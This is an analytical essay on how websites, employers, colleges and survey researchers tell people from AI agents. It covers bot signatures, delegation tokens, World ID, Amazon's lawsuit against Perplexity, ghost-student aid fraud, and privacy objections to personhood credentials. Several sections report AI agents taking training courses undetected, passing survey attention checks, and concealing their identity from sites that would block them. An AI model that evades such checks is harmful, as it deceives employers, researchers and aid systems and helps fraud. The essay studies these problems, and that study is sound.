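With Web Bot Auth, the company that runs a bot signs each request with a private key, and the website checks the signature against the company's public key. OpenAI, Google, Amazon's cloud division and Cloudflare already sign some requests this way. The signature identifies the company but not the customer, and Cloudflare wants to keep it that way because a signature for each customer would let sites track people across the web. A site that sees abuse from a signed agent can complain to the company, but it needs something like the tokens above to stop one customer without blocking the rest.

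A signature from the company also doesn't show that a customer asked for anything. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South et al., 2025) proposes a record of delegation, meaning a person's authorisation for an agent to act for them. The proposal extends the protocols behind "Log in with" buttons. One token identifies the person, another identifies the agent, and a third, which the person issues, connects the two and states what the agent may do. Ana might allow her agent to spend up to $80 on one ticket this week. If it tried to buy four, the site could see that it had exceeded its authority, and in a dispute the record would show what Ana had allowed.

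World's system gives a site less detail about the task but gives the person more privacy. Its AgentKit and World ID for agents let someone who has verified at an Orb attach proof of that to an agent. The ticket site can then confirm that a unique person is behind the agent without identifying them. It could apply one limit to all the agents a person runs, which would stop the tout more effectively than the price of a subscription.

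| What the agent presents | What the site can check | What it still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Web Bot Auth signature | Which company runs the agent | Which customer it acts for, and whether they asked for this |
| Delegation record | Who authorised the agent, and to do what | Whether that person has other accounts |
| World ID for agents | That a verified person stands behind the agent | Who the person is, and what they asked for |
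| PACT Credential | That the visitor is within the limit | Whether the visitor is a person or an agent |

### Amazon and agents that stay silent

All these schemes rely on agents having a reason to identify themselves, but an agent that expects a site to block it has a reason not to. This is the issue in Amazon's dispute with the AI company Perplexity, whose browser, Comet, includes an Assistant that can shop in a customer's Amazon account. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that it would not authorise such products, and Perplexity declined to send a label that would have let Amazon recognise the Assistant and block it.

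Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and a similar California law. In March 2026 a district court ordered Perplexity to keep the Assistant off Amazon's site. The appeals court paused that order within days, as Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported, and lifted it on August 4.

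Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the decision depended on who had "accessed" Amazon's computers. The Assistant takes screenshots of the customer's browser and sends them to Perplexity, whose servers send back instructions. The customer's own computer then communicates with Amazon. The judges concluded that the customer was entering Amazon's system and using the Assistant as a tool, so Amazon was unlikely to win its hacking claims against Perplexity.

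That reasoning is close to Cloudflare's point about the ticket, but it depends heavily on the technical arrangement. The court left open whether an AI company could be liable if its agent acted with more autonomy or if its servers contacted the website directly, as many agents that run in data centres do. It also left open claims for breach of contract. It ruled only on a temporary order, so the case itself is undecided.

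Mozilla had joined a brief by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026) supporting Perplexity. Amazon asked the court to reconsider, arguing that website owners had lost some power to set terms for agents (MediaPost, *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban*). The court refused on September 10 (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

Amazon then turned to contract law. Its amended complaint of September 21 also accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). Amazon had also begun to block Meta's assistant Muse after Meta declined to remove Amazon from it. Customers who sent Muse to the store saw a notice that an unauthorised agent violated the conditions of use they had agreed to. So for now, an agent like Comet's that doesn't identify itself probably isn't hacking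 under these laws, but its maker may still face a contract claim, and websites remain free to block the agent if they can recognise it.

A rate limit wouldn't settle this dispute. Amazon complains that Muse doesn't identify itself, appears to store customers' login details (which Meta says it can't see), and bypasses the personalised parts of the shopping pages. Like the newspaper, Amazon wants the customer to see the page. An agent that looks at ten kettles and buys one could do everything Amazon objects to without exceeding any sensible limit.

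### What a limit on requests can't establish

A charge can do more than a cap in some settings outside the web. In the complaint office example, a cap of two complaints per person would not stop any of the 9,000 small claims. Because those claims are worth only $5 each, a $6 fee would stop them all while still letting in every strong claim, including those of the 200 people who could never manage the form. This would cut the office's reading time from 1,667 hours to about 167.

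But the fee works this well only because everyone in the example has $6 to spare. A real office would lose some strong claims from people who don't, and it would no longer receive claims for small losses.

Caps and charges don't help an institution that needs a person to think about or learn something. An agent that takes a compliance course needs only one account and perhaps a hundred page views in an afternoon, so even the strictest PACT Moderator would have no reason to refuse it. If the agent also presented a delegation record, the employer would know who had delegated the training, but not whether anyone had learned from it.

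The same is true of consent. If Ana authorises an agent to open an account for her, the agent can click "I agree" under forty pages of terms. The delegation record may help make her answerable for that click, but it isn't evidence that she read the terms.

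## The case for changing training, attendance and survey requirements

Employers can try to catch agents that take compliance courses, or they can reconsider the courses themselves. The argument for reconsidering them is that completion records never measured learning, since they show only that somebody reached the last page. On this view, before trying to keep agents out of a course, an employer should work out what the course was for, then either find a better way to achieve that purpose or drop the course.

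The chief technology officer of Ethena, which sells training, supports changing training requirements. Ethena expects agents to adapt faster than any control and advises companies to ask why employees skip training. The chief technology officer of Absorb Software, which sells training systems, argues in HRMorning's *How Agentic AI in Training Is Shifting HR Oversight in 2026* that employers should check whether staff apply what they have learned. Both companies would gain if employers agreed and bought new courses. Better evidence comes from research on whether ordinary training worked before agents could take it.

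### What agents do to training records

In a recording published in August 2025 by Ethena, a training vendor, ChatGPT's agent takes an anti-harassment course. According to Radical Compliance's *Using AI Agents to Cheat on Training*, the agent waits for a video to load, plays it and answers questions about it, changing one answer from "no" to "yes" before submitting. Ethena told HR Brew that it had tried several vendors' courses, including its own, and found the problem "widespread".

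The test showed that an ordinary consumer product could finish some courses. Ethena didn't report how many courses, attempts or failures there were, so readers can't calculate a success rate. It said the agent avoided detection, but not what detection measures, if any, the agent had faced. The test also doesn't show how many employees use agents to complete their training. HRMorning writes that "many" already do but gives no figure, while Ethena thought in 2025 that few did.

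Another large training company told Radical Compliance that its systems would recognise AI-generated answers and that its courses require actions too advanced for an agent. It offered no test results either, and agents have improved a great deal since then.

Many of the compliance officers who joined the debate doubted that employees would bother to delegate their training to AI agents. One said the company's training wasn't enough of a nuisance. Radical Compliance largely agreed, but raised a concern about hard courses, such as medical procedures or aircraft safety. Employees have more reason to delegate a hard course, and more people could get hurt if they do. An aircraft manufacturer would also have to convince its insurer that its staff had taken the training themselves, and it is unclear what evidence an insurer would accept.

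In July 2025, a partner at the accounting firm KPMG Australia used an AI tool, though not an agent, to help answer a test question in a mandatory course on AI. Staff were supposed to download a reference manual, but the partner, a registered company auditor, uploaded it to the tool, as City AM's *KPMG partner fined for using AI to cheat on internal training* describes. The firm fined the partner A$10,000 and ordered a retest, according to The Irish Times' *KPMG partner in Australia fined over using AI to pass AI test* (2026).

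KPMG had found 28 cases of AI misuse in that financial year, after introducing new monitoring tools in 2024, according to HRD's *KPMG partner fined over AI exam breach*. We can't tell how common the practice is without knowing how many tests were taken. KPMG's staff also cheated widely on internal tests between 2016 and 2020, before generative AI tools were widely available. The US audit regulator fined the firm $450,000 for that in 2021, according to Soyoung Ho's *U.S. Audit Regulator Disciplines KPMG Australia for Cheating by its Auditors*.

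The partner's case also raises the question of whether auditors must know the material or only be able to find it. KPMG's chief executive acknowledged that staff use AI tools every day, so an auditor who asks one to search a manual during the test may be doing what they would do at work. The firm has to decide which ability it requires, because the two call for different tests.

### Whether training worked before agents could take it

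*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian et al., 2025) studied two common kinds of anti-phishing training at UC San Diego Health, a large hospital system. In phishing, an attacker sends an email that tricks people into clicking a harmful link or giving away a password. For eight months in 2023, the hospital sent each of 19,789 employees one simulated phishing email a month and recorded who clicked.

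The first kind of training was a mandatory annual online course for all employees, with videos and quizzes. Earlier studies found that people forget most of what such courses teach within months. If the course had worked, people who had just taken it should have clicked less often than people who took it long ago. Ho and colleagues found no significant difference, even between those who had taken it in the past month and those who were overdue for a repeat. They did not assign the training dates at random, and the comparison can't rule out a lasting benefit that everybody shared. But it gives the hospital little reason to think that employees whose training is up to date are more careful.

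The second kind of training appeared on screen when somebody clicked on a simulated phishing email. The hospital randomly assigned employees to one of four versions of the training or to a control group that saw only an error page. The trained groups' average click rate was 1.7 percentage points lower. The choice of email made a much larger difference: 1.8% of recipients clicked on a message about their Outlook password, while 30.8% clicked on one about vacation policy.

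The effect was probably small partly because few employees read the material. More than half of the sessions ended within 10 seconds, and employees completed only 24% of them. People who finished an interactive version were 19% less likely to click on a later email than those who started one and gave up. Those who finished may have been more careful to begin with, but finishing a plain page of advice brought no such benefit, which suggests that the exercises themselves helped. Spending more time on the pages did not help overall, so a minimum viewing time would probably achieve little.

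If an agent had taken all of this on-screen training for the hospital's staff, they would have clicked on about 17 more of every 1,000 emails. An earlier experiment that Ho and colleagues cite found that training worked no better than a short email that warned of the consequences of failing again. Much of the benefit may therefore come from the reminder, which takes a few seconds to read.

Harassment training has a mixed record too. In *The Promise and Peril of Sexual Harassment Programs* (2019), the sociologists Frank Dobbin and Alexandra Kalev analysed data from 805 US companies over 32 years. They had no direct measure of harassment, so they tracked the share of managers who were women, since women often leave a job after being harassed. That share rose after companies began to train managers to notice trouble and step in. It fell after companies began to train all employees in what behaviour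 was forbidden, though completion records would have looked equally good in both cases. The companies chose when to start, so other changes may explain part of the pattern.

These studies support replacing or dropping many general awareness courses, but they do not apply to training in a difficult skill, such as operating a crane, where a trainee who learns nothing may be unable to do the job.

### What a weak requirement still does in law

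A training course can help an employer in court even if nobody learns from it. In 1998 the US Supreme Court gave employers a defence for cases where a supervisor harasses an employee but doesn't dismiss, demote or otherwise formally penalise them. The employer must show that it took reasonable care to prevent and correct harassment, and that the employee unreasonably failed to use the ways to complain that it offered. Training records help to show the first, and they also help with the second because the course normally explains how to complain.

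Records also support disciplinary action, as long as the employee really took the course. Radical Compliance suggests that companies expressly require employees to take courses themselves and have them certify that they did not use AI. It concedes that this may not stop anyone, but it would give the company grounds to punish those it catches. KPMG could fine its partner because it had such a policy.

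One reply is that it doesn't take 45 minutes to tell people about a rule. A company could ask everybody to sign one page that states the rule and explains how to complain. An employee might have an agent sign that too, but would still be answerable for the signature.

However, holding employees answerable for a notice they never read can hurt the people it was written to protect. Someone whose agent signed the notice may later face harassment without knowing where to complain, and the employer could use the signature against them. A company that replaces its course with a one-page notice also takes a legal risk, because a court may decide that the notice shows less care than a course with a quiz. Where a law or settlement requires training, the company can't drop it, however little it achieves, unless the regulator changes the requirement.

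### Attendance without anybody in the room

Some employers monitor how often remote staff use their keyboard and mouse. Some staff have used "mouse jigglers", cheap devices that keep the pointer moving while nobody is at the desk. In 2024 the bank Wells Fargo dismissed more than a dozen employees over simulated keyboard activity. Faking activity doesn't require AI, because the employer is measuring movement instead of work.

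A lecture attendance form has the same weakness if students can open it anywhere. In autumn 2025, two professors at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign found that students in an introductory data science course had somehow filled in the daily form without being in the lecture hall (The Daily Illini, 2025). After the professors confronted them, the students sent dozens of strikingly similar apologies, many beginning "I sincerely apologize", which the professors concluded AI had written (Vigdor and Ziegler, 2025). The apologies were AI's only known part in this, and students could have faked their attendance without it.

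The university could make the attendance form harder to cheat, or it could stop recording attendance and rely on exams. If lectures help students learn, those who skip them should do worse in the exam, and if lectures don't help, there is little reason to take attendance. The best reason to keep the form is that it can identify a struggling student in the third week, when a teacher can still help, rather than at the final exam.

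### Ghost students

A college may treat log-ins and submitted work as signs that a student is taking part in an online course. Criminals exploit this to steal US student aid. They enrol "ghost students" under stolen identities, apply for federal grants and loans, and collect whatever is left after the college deducts tuition and fees. According to *Inside the growing student loan fraud scam* (Blake, 2026), automated systems can submit an application within seconds, while a person might have needed 20 to 30 minutes.

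TechSpot's *"Ghost students" stole millions in federal aid* (2026) reports that AI also completes coursework and sometimes fakes attendance in online classes. Homework is a poor defence, as in a case described by Fortune (2025) where an impostor answered homework meant to prove that the students were real.

This fraud is older than AI agents. The U.S. Department of Justice describes a Detroit scheme that ran for a decade and used more than 1,000 fake students. An Ohio indictment alleges that a man received nearly $15,000 and that about $6,000 of it went to a person in Africa who did the coursework (U.S. Department of Justice, 2026). If an agent can do that coursework for a few dollars, the fraudster keeps nearly all the money and can run many more fake students at once.

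Estimates of the losses vary. The Education Department has identified more than 830,000 potentially fraudulent aid accounts. TechSpot reports that the FBI had found more than $32 million in losses, and that the Justice Department expected close to $130 million if all those accounts proved fake. Blake reports that by late November an FBI official was describing the $130 million as already stolen.

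Even if the higher figure is right, most of the accounts probably never received any money. One defendant allegedly received more than 700 deposits totaling $1.44 million, or about $2,000 each. At that average, $130 million would be about 63,000 deposits, fewer than one for every 13 accounts.

California shows the same gap between attempts and losses. Its community colleges identified 31.4% of their 2024 applications as fraudulent. Between March 2024 and March 2025, they lost about $10 million of roughly $2 billion in federal aid, or 0.5%, according to Open the Books' *"Ghost Students" Still Collecting Fraudulent Federal, State Aid*. Fake students also fill classes that real students need, and one professor told Open the Books that half the names on a class list could be removed as fake.

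The government responded mainly with identity checks. In June 2025 the Education Department announced a temporary rule requiring some first-time applicants to prove who they are, and in April 2026 it built fraud screening into the aid application form. The U.S. Department of Education (2025) says its controls stopped more than $1 billion in attempted fraud in 2025. That total doesn't measure how many real students gave up when asked for proof of identity.

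In June 2026 the House of Representatives passed the No Aid for Ghost Students Act by 249 votes to 172. The bill would require the department to screen every application, and colleges to check any flagged applicant in person or by live video before paying out aid. Congress was still considering the bill at the end of November, and the FBI had 47 investigations under way.

The checks seem to help. California officials say fraud is slowing and colleges lost far less to it this year than before, which they attribute to identity verification, better detection and closer scrutiny (El Reportero, 2026). This is a counterexample to the view that institutions should change a requirement before they add checks to enforce it. A college has to know that it is paying a real student, and changing the coursework cannot establish that.

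State Center Community College District reduced its losses partly by taking longer to pay out aid, according to ABC30's *'Ghost Students'* (2026). The delay requires a fraudster to keep each fake student active for longer, which used to take a lot of work but takes little with an agent. It also hurts real students who need the money for rent.

An identity check at enrolment also doesn't stop a real student from sending an agent to class. Making sure that students learn is a separate problem from stopping the theft of aid, and it still requires some form of assessment.

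### Surveys and attention checks

Survey researchers want to know what people think, so they can't accept an agent's answers in place of a person's. Many use attention checks to find respondents who aren't reading. These are questions with a known right answer, such as an instruction to tick "strongly disagree".

Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an AI respondent and tested it on a wide range of these checks, including logic puzzles and "reverse shibboleths". Reverse shibboleths are questions designed to expose software, such as ones that a model can answer easily but most people can't. The AI respondent passed 99.8% of attention checks, and its answers were coherent enough to look like a person's.

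With a pass rate that high, the checks can make a sample worse. Suppose 1,000 responses come from 900 people and 100 agents, and the survey has five checks. If people pass each check 95% of the time and the results are independent, about 696 of them pass all five. If agents pass each check 99.8% of the time, about 99 of them pass all five. The researcher throws out more than 200 people and one agent, and the agents' share of the sample rises from 10% to more than 12%.

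A small number of agents can reverse the result of a close poll if they all answer the same way. If 1,000 people split 510 to 490, for example, 21 more responses for the losing side would change the outcome to 511 to 510.

Westwood showed that an agent can pass the checks, but not how often agents take real surveys. In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue that the study describes a narrower danger than its title suggests. They distinguish people who use AI to help with some answers, agents that complete a survey after a person gives them the link, and agents that operate on a survey company's platform without human involvement. Westwood tested the second kind. An agent of the third kind would also need a believable account history and would have to pass checks on devices and on patterns across many surveys.

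Rothschild and colleagues also complain that Westwood withheld the code, so other researchers can't repeat the test. Publishing it would have given fraudsters a working tool, but withholding it does make the result harder to check. The journal that published Westwood's study rejected the group's reply. One of the group works for the survey company Prolific, and another used to advise it.

Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a 2026 study, also funded by Prolific, of how often AI takes real surveys. The researchers collected about 4,800 responses through 12 companies, and Prolific's detection tool flagged fewer than 1% as probably not written by a human. It flagged about 16% of 400 responses from a thirteenth source, Amazon's Mechanical Turk. The flagged responses were poor, while AI chatbots that the researchers ran on the same survey outperformed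 people on nearly every measure, so the researchers think most of the flagged responses came from old-fashioned scripts.

The tool had correctly identified all 125 AI responses and all 124 human ones in an earlier test. But a test with only 124 human responses can't rule out that the tool wrongly flags up to about 2.4% of people, so every flag at the 12 companies might be a mistake. The tool might also miss agents built to avoid detection. Westwood declined to take part and objects that outsiders can't check the tool because Prolific hasn't released it.

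Human fraud is probably still a larger problem than AI agents. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* reports that a researcher found Facebook posts selling Mechanical Turk worker accounts and social networks where people trade tips on getting into paid surveys. These people can read an attention check as well as anyone, so a better check would not solve the problem even if agents disappeared.

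The large gap between Mechanical Turk and the other companies suggests that researchers should worry more about where they find respondents than about which checks they add. They could pay for a panel from a company that knows its members, or invite people by post. Both options cost more per answer, so a researcher with a fixed budget would survey fewer people. Interviewing everyone in person would keep agents out, but the study's lead author, who works for Prolific, calls that "extremely regressive" because in-person samples are usually less diverse.

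### What the replacements cost, and who bears the burden

Ethena recommends a "test-out", in which employees who pass a quiz at the start can skip the course. It says that, on average, 80% of its customers' employees pass, saving 45 to 60 minutes each. A company with 1,000 staff would save 600 to 800 hours. The pass rate suggests that most courses teach people what they already know, or that the quiz is too easy. Ethena admits that an AI agent could pass the quiz too. An unsupervised test-out is still worthwhile, but mainly because employees spend less time on a weak requirement.

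Stronger replacements put a person in front of an examiner or observe how people behave. The entries in this table are judgements.

| Replacement | What it can establish | Main cost | Who may find it hardest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oral questioning | Whether someone can explain a rule and apply it to a new case | An examiner's time for every person | People who stammer, are very anxious or are less fluent in the language |
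| Supervised test | What someone can do without help | A room, a supervisor and travel | People who live far away, care for relatives or can't easily write by hand |
| Practical drill | How someone acts in a realistic situation | Designing and repeating the drill | People who happen to get the most difficult version |
| Measured outcomes | Whether behaviour changed across a group | Good records and a long wait | People whom managers judge on events outside their control |

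Replacing a course with oral questioning can save time. A 45-minute course takes 1,000 employees 750 hours. A ten-minute conversation with each of them takes about 333 hours, counting both the employee's and the examiner's time. But the examiner has to know the subject and judge everybody by the same standard, and somebody has to arrange 1,000 appointments. A university teacher who gives 300 students a 15-minute oral exam each spends 75 hours on it, or about two working weeks.

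Supervised tests can reveal gaps in learning that unsupervised work hides. In autumn 2025, teachers of an introductory computer science course at the University of Chicago reported low exam scores alongside heavy use of chatbots for homework, according to the Chicago Maroon. They said they were rethinking how they assess and grade students. Fox News' *Educators warn AI debate has focused too much on cheating* (2026) reports that other educators are returning to handwritten exams. But a compulsory exam on campus could defeat the purpose of an online course for a student who took it because of a job or a disability.

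Drills come closest to measuring what an employer wants to know. The UC San Diego emails were drills that recorded what people did in their own inboxes during a normal working day. But a single drill reveals little about one person. Over eight months, 56% of employees clicked at least once, and an employee who got the vacation email was about 17 times as likely to click as one who got the Outlook email. The hospital could use the results to compare kinds of training, but ranking employees by one email would have been unfair, and the hospital had promised staff that the results would not affect their jobs.

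Companies can judge training by its outcomes instead of by tests. Radical Compliance advises them to compare training records with audits and misconduct reports, since excellent quiz scores suggest that nobody is learning if misconduct hasn't changed. But most companies have too few serious cases to show quickly whether training works. If reports of harassment fall from four in one year to two in the next, the change could easily be chance. Reports may also rise after good training, because more people know how to complain.

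An employer that keeps its online course still has to decide what help agents may give. Suppose a blind employee's screen reader can't operate a quiz that requires dragging boxes. An agent could read out the question and move the boxes while the employee chooses the answers. It could also translate the course for an employee who speaks its language poorly. A pledge not to use any AI would forbid both kinds of help, even though the employees do all the learning. Such employees are like the 200 people in the complaint office example who had been kept out by the form.

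A better rule would let an agent operate the page and explain the material but require the employee to choose the answers. The company's training system may not detect whether the employee followed this rule, but a short conversation afterwards would show whether they understood the material, whatever help they used. Someone who finds speaking difficult could answer in writing or take part in a drill instead.

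## The case against personhood checks

Some critics would rather put up with more automated traffic than require personhood checks, because websites can't easily make exceptions for people who struggle with them. An employer can offer a written test to someone who finds speaking difficult because it knows who that person is, but a stranger who asks to skip a website's check might be running a thousand accounts. Critics also object that some people can't get a credential, that those who do lose some privacy, and that whoever runs the system gains power over everyone who needs it.

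### People who can't get a credential

Ana keeps her credential on her phone, but many people don't have a suitable phone. Wired-Gov's *Policy Brief*, on a British plan for digital ID, reports that almost 4.5 million UK adults have no smartphone, including more than one in four people over 75. About 1.6 million people are offline. The Institute of Development Studies (IDS) puts the number of people without smartphones much lower, at just over 1.5 million, but also reports that 4.5 million people in England lack the skills to use digital systems.

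If a quarter of the 200 people in the complaint office example have no smartphone, 50 can't hold a credential like Ana's. An agent could fill in the form for them, but it couldn't enrol in their place, so the office would shut them out again.

Others live too far from an enrolment point. In May 2025, soon after World's US launch, only six locations in the country had an Orb, according to Privacy Guides' *Sam Altman Wants Your Eyeball* (2025). Fortune (2025) reports that the company plans to put self-service Orbs in shops, where people could use them like cash machines. That would help people in cities sooner than people in remote areas.

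Requiring documents excludes a different group. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, points out that even people who normally have identification can be without it when a licence expires or while they wait for a replacement. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain Ethereum, writes in *Does digital ID have risks even if it's ZK-wrapped?* (2025) that stateless people may have no passport and that an injury can make a biometric scan impossible. Even a CNN reporter's contact lenses were enough to stop an Orb from working, according to Biometric Update's *World puzzled by lack of public trust in massive technology corporations*.

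Supporters reply that people can have several ways to enrol. Adler and colleagues don't require biometrics, and World accepts a selfie or a government document for its lower levels of verification. But Axios reports that each company using World ID chooses the level it requires. A person with a damaged iris therefore can't use a service that requires the Orb, even if they have a valid passport.

A second way to prove personhood helps less if the same people fail both. Suppose 5% of people can't use documents and 10% can't reach or use a scanner. If the two problems are unrelated, 0.5% of people can use neither. If everyone who can't use documents also can't reach or use a scanner, the figure is 5%. Poverty and disability can cause both problems, so the share of people who can use neither is probably higher than it would be if the problems were unrelated.

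### What a holder gives up

When World launched, the American privacy group EPIC (2023) called it "a potential privacy nightmare". EPIC warned that the company could misuse people's biometric data or lose it to thieves, and that people can't change their irises if that happens. An analysis from INSS, part of the US National Defense University, adds that whoever controls the Orbs could track people across borders. World says it has deleted its old iris codes and splits new ones among several parties. Issuers that rely on passports avoid the biometric risk, though they may learn applicants' names.

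Buterin's criticism has shifted in a similar way. In a 2023 essay, he argued that even with perfect software, the Orb's maker could hide a back door in the device and create any number of fake people. In 2025, he criticized the rule of one identity per person, an objection that applies even if a system uses no biometrics and works as intended.

Keeping a pseudonym usually requires more than one account. An ordinary person can easily get about five Google accounts today. Someone might use one account under their own name and another to discuss an illness or criticise an employer. If a social network accepts only one account per credential, that person has to choose between the named account and the pseudonymous one. Buterin expects most networks to give each user one lasting pseudonym because that suits their business, even though the cryptography could support more.

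Zero-knowledge proofs also can't protect Ana from someone with power over her. The proofs hide her secret number *s*, but a government could force her to reveal it, then compute her pseudonym H(*s*, A) for any service A and, with access to the service's records, find her account. With ordinary accounts, she could admit to two and hide a third. Buterin points out that the United States already requires some visa applicants to make their social media accounts public, and that an employer could make similar demands.

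Adler and colleagues' unlinkable pseudonyms protect against a different threat, the risk of services pooling their records. Buterin describes a partial defence against coercion, in which Ana and the service compute her pseudonym together, so that she can't prove which account is hers without the service's help. This makes coercion harder, but the service has to stay in operation and could itself come under pressure.

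A larger fixed number of identities wouldn't solve the problem either. If everyone knows that each person has five, an official can demand all five. Word choice and posting times can also link accounts that a person keeps separate. Thirty-three yes-or-no facts are enough to single out one person among eight billion, if each fact halves the number of candidates. AI tools make such facts easier to collect, with or without a credential.

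### Buterin's alternative

Buterin would keep some form of identity system. Charging for each account would stop many spammers, but it would exclude people who can't pay and let rich people buy influence. He proposes making each additional identity more expensive than the last, so that *N* identities cost *N*² rather than *N*.

The formula comes from voting. Suppose A has ten times B's resources and can buy ten times as many votes. A also has ten times as much money at stake, so each vote is worth ten times as much to A. Together, A's votes are worth 100 times as much to A as B's are to B. If power grows with the square of the number of identities, the total price should too. If one identity costs $1, three cost $9 and a thousand cost $1 million, instead of $1,000 at a flat $1 each.

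To charge this price directly, a system would have to know that a thousand identities belong to one person, which is what pseudonyms are meant to hide. Buterin admits that the ideal is hard to achieve and suggests approximating it with "plural identity", in which no single issuer dominates. People could identify themselves through a passport, an old email account or acquaintances who vouch for them, and services would accept many such proofs. Each extra proof is harder to get than the last, but no official can be sure of having seen all of a person's proofs.

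Human Passport, formerly Gitcoin Passport, already does something similar for projects that distribute grants. It combines many weak signs that an account belongs to a real person into one score, according to IPTF's *Resilient plural identity*.

Plural identity suits a forum better than a strict vote, in which people with extra credentials would get extra votes. Buterin accepts some duplication so that people can have pseudonyms, and argues that many systems only need to prevent large-scale manipulation. He also warns that plural identity's advantages disappear if one form of ID nears 100% of the market, because services could then demand it from everyone.

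### What regulators and courts decided about World

World has had to defend its biometric scans in many countries. In March 2024, Spain's data protection authority (AEPD) banned it for up to three months from collecting data in the country. The AEPD had received complaints that World gave people too little information, scanned minors and prevented people from withdrawing consent, according to its *The Agency orders a precautionary measure* (2024). World asked Spain's National Court to suspend the ban, but the court refused because it gave more weight to the public interest in data protection than to the company's mainly financial interest (Audiencia Nacional, 2024).

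After the ban expired, the company made a binding promise not to resume before the end of the year or a final decision in Bavaria, according to *Worldcoin zobowiązuje się do zaprzestania działalności w Hiszpanii* (2025) by the Polish authority, UODO. Bavaria's authority led the European case because the company had its European base there.

On December 19, 2024, Bavaria's data protection authority, BayLDA (2024), ordered World to obtain explicit consent for some steps and to delete certain data collected without a sufficient legal basis. World also had to provide, within a month of the order becoming final, a deletion procedure that complied with the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). World appealed. It said it had already deleted its old iris data, according to ID Tech's *German Regulator Orders Worldcoin to Delete Biometric Data Over GDPR Violations* (2024). A September 2026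 overview by Proof of Talk, a blockchain conference, describes the legal question as still unsettled.

The GDPR doesn't apply to anonymous data, so the question is whether splitting an iris code makes it anonymous. World told the Spanish authority in January 2026 that its current system anonymises data once it leaves the Orb, and that it planned to reopen in Barcelona. It also said that users now had direct control over their biometric data.

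In its *Advertencia* (2026), the AEPD observed that World uses the code to check whether a person has enrolled before, so the code appears to meet the GDPR's definition of biometric data. It also doubted that users fully control their data, since they can reach it only through the company's app. It said World's documents had not settled whether the scans were necessary and proportionate, a question that includes considering a non-biometric alternative.

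PPC Land's *Spain's data regulator warns World's iris scan operator over GDPR risks* explains that the February warning was neither a fine nor a finding that World had broken the law. World still postponed its Spanish relaunch, according to MLex's *'Tools for Humanity' Spanish relaunch postponed due to privacy concerns, DPA says* (2026).

If the Spanish view prevails, any issuer will find it hard to search for duplicate irises without meeting the strict rules on biometric data, because the search depends on recognising the same eye again. Splitting the iris code makes theft much harder, but the system can still recognise the same eye.

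Authorities outside Europe have mostly objected to how World obtained consent or operated locally.

| Date | Authority | Main ground | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Brazil's data protection authority | Payment can undermine free consent | Stop paying people for scans |
| May 2025 | Indonesia's communications ministry | Missing local registration | Suspend the service |
| May 2025 | Kenya's High Court | No impact assessment, and consent obtained with about 7,000 shillings in cryptocurrency | Delete the data of more than 300,000 people within seven days |
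| October 2025 | Philippine privacy commission | Invalid consent | Stop collecting data |
| October 2025 | Colombia's consumer and data regulator | Breach of data protection law | Close operations |
| November 2025 | Thailand's data protection committee | Breach of data protection law | Stop scanning and delete the records of about 1.2 million people |

Proof of Talk's overview reports no reversal of the Kenyan or Thai order. World could address some of these objections by changing how it recruits people. In Spain, it planned to replace payments in its digital currency with benefits such as subscriptions. But a subscription can also persuade a poor person to accept a scan they would otherwise refuse. An issuer that didn't scan bodies or pay applicants would avoid most of these disputes.

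### Who decides who may take part

Even supporters accept that issuers would be powerful. DiResta, who argues for proof of personhood, calls it "constitutional infrastructure" because it will affect who can speak and do business online. Freethink's *Can humans purge the bots without sacrificing our privacy?* (2024), which describes Adler and colleagues' proposal, notes that a repressive government could refuse credentials to its opponents if it were the only issuer. If credentials expire, an issuer could also refuse them at each renewal.

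EFF makes a similar argument against using zero-knowledge proofs to check ages online. A government could press an issuer to cut off one person's access, and the issuer might track every use of a credential. Ana's issuer can't track her this way, because her phone sends proofs to a service without contacting the issuer. AVPA, the trade association for age-checking companies, replies that tracking results from poor design and that independent audits can detect it.

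That reply is right about the mathematics, but it protects users only if the systems they use implement it. EFF reported in August 2026 that the EU's age-checking app enabled its zero-knowledge features only in a closed demonstration version. A researcher had also tricked the app into accepting the same proof of age repeatedly. EFF opposes all mandatory age checks, so better cryptography wouldn't change its position.

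Credentials issued for one purpose may also end up being used for others, as Cloudflare concedes about its own tokens. Zero-knowledge proofs don't limit what a site may ask for. A European wallet could warn users about excessive requests by checking a certificate that lists what a service may ask for, but the digital rights group epicenter.works complained in March 2026 that the EU had made those certificates optional.

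The blog rud.is argues against PACT, the proposed system of anonymous access tokens. Its author, who measures internet traffic, accepts most of the cryptography but objects that nobody has settled who may issue tokens. Google and Microsoft already run large account systems, and Cloudflare handles traffic for many websites. The author fears that a few such companies would decide which visitors count as legitimate, and that the people they refuse would have no say.

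The blog describes a "ratchet" that could make PACT's tokens necessary without anyone deciding to require them, even though PACT's partners present them as optional. Suppose a site has 9,000 human visitors and 1,000 abusive bots, and no bot has a token. When 10% of the people have tokens, bots make up 11% of the visitors without one. When 95% of the people have them, bots make up 69%, and it becomes reasonable for the site to distrust all visitors without tokens, including the remaining 450 people, whose behavior hasn't changed.

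In Mozilla's design, those 450 people could still solve a CAPTCHA or log in. But CAPTCHAs are likely to get harder for people, so they may become a worse alternative just as this group comes to depend on them. Archives, researchers who scan the internet and people who use unusual browsers could also have trouble getting tokens.

The blog also questions how urgent the problem is. It reports that Cloudflare counted only requests for web pages when it claimed that bots make up more than half of traffic, and that people still account for about two-thirds of all traffic.

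World raises a concern about control because its co-founder, Sam Altman, also leads OpenAI, whose tools help people make the kind of bots that World guards against. EPIC objected in 2023 that World would put his company "at the center of digital governance". This conflict of interest is a good reason to want outside audits and other issuers, but it isn't evidence that World's technology fails. Bots would still be a problem if OpenAI closed, because other companies make capable models.

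### Which schemes each objection affects

Some of these objections disappear with a different design, while others apply to any personhood check that many sites adopt.

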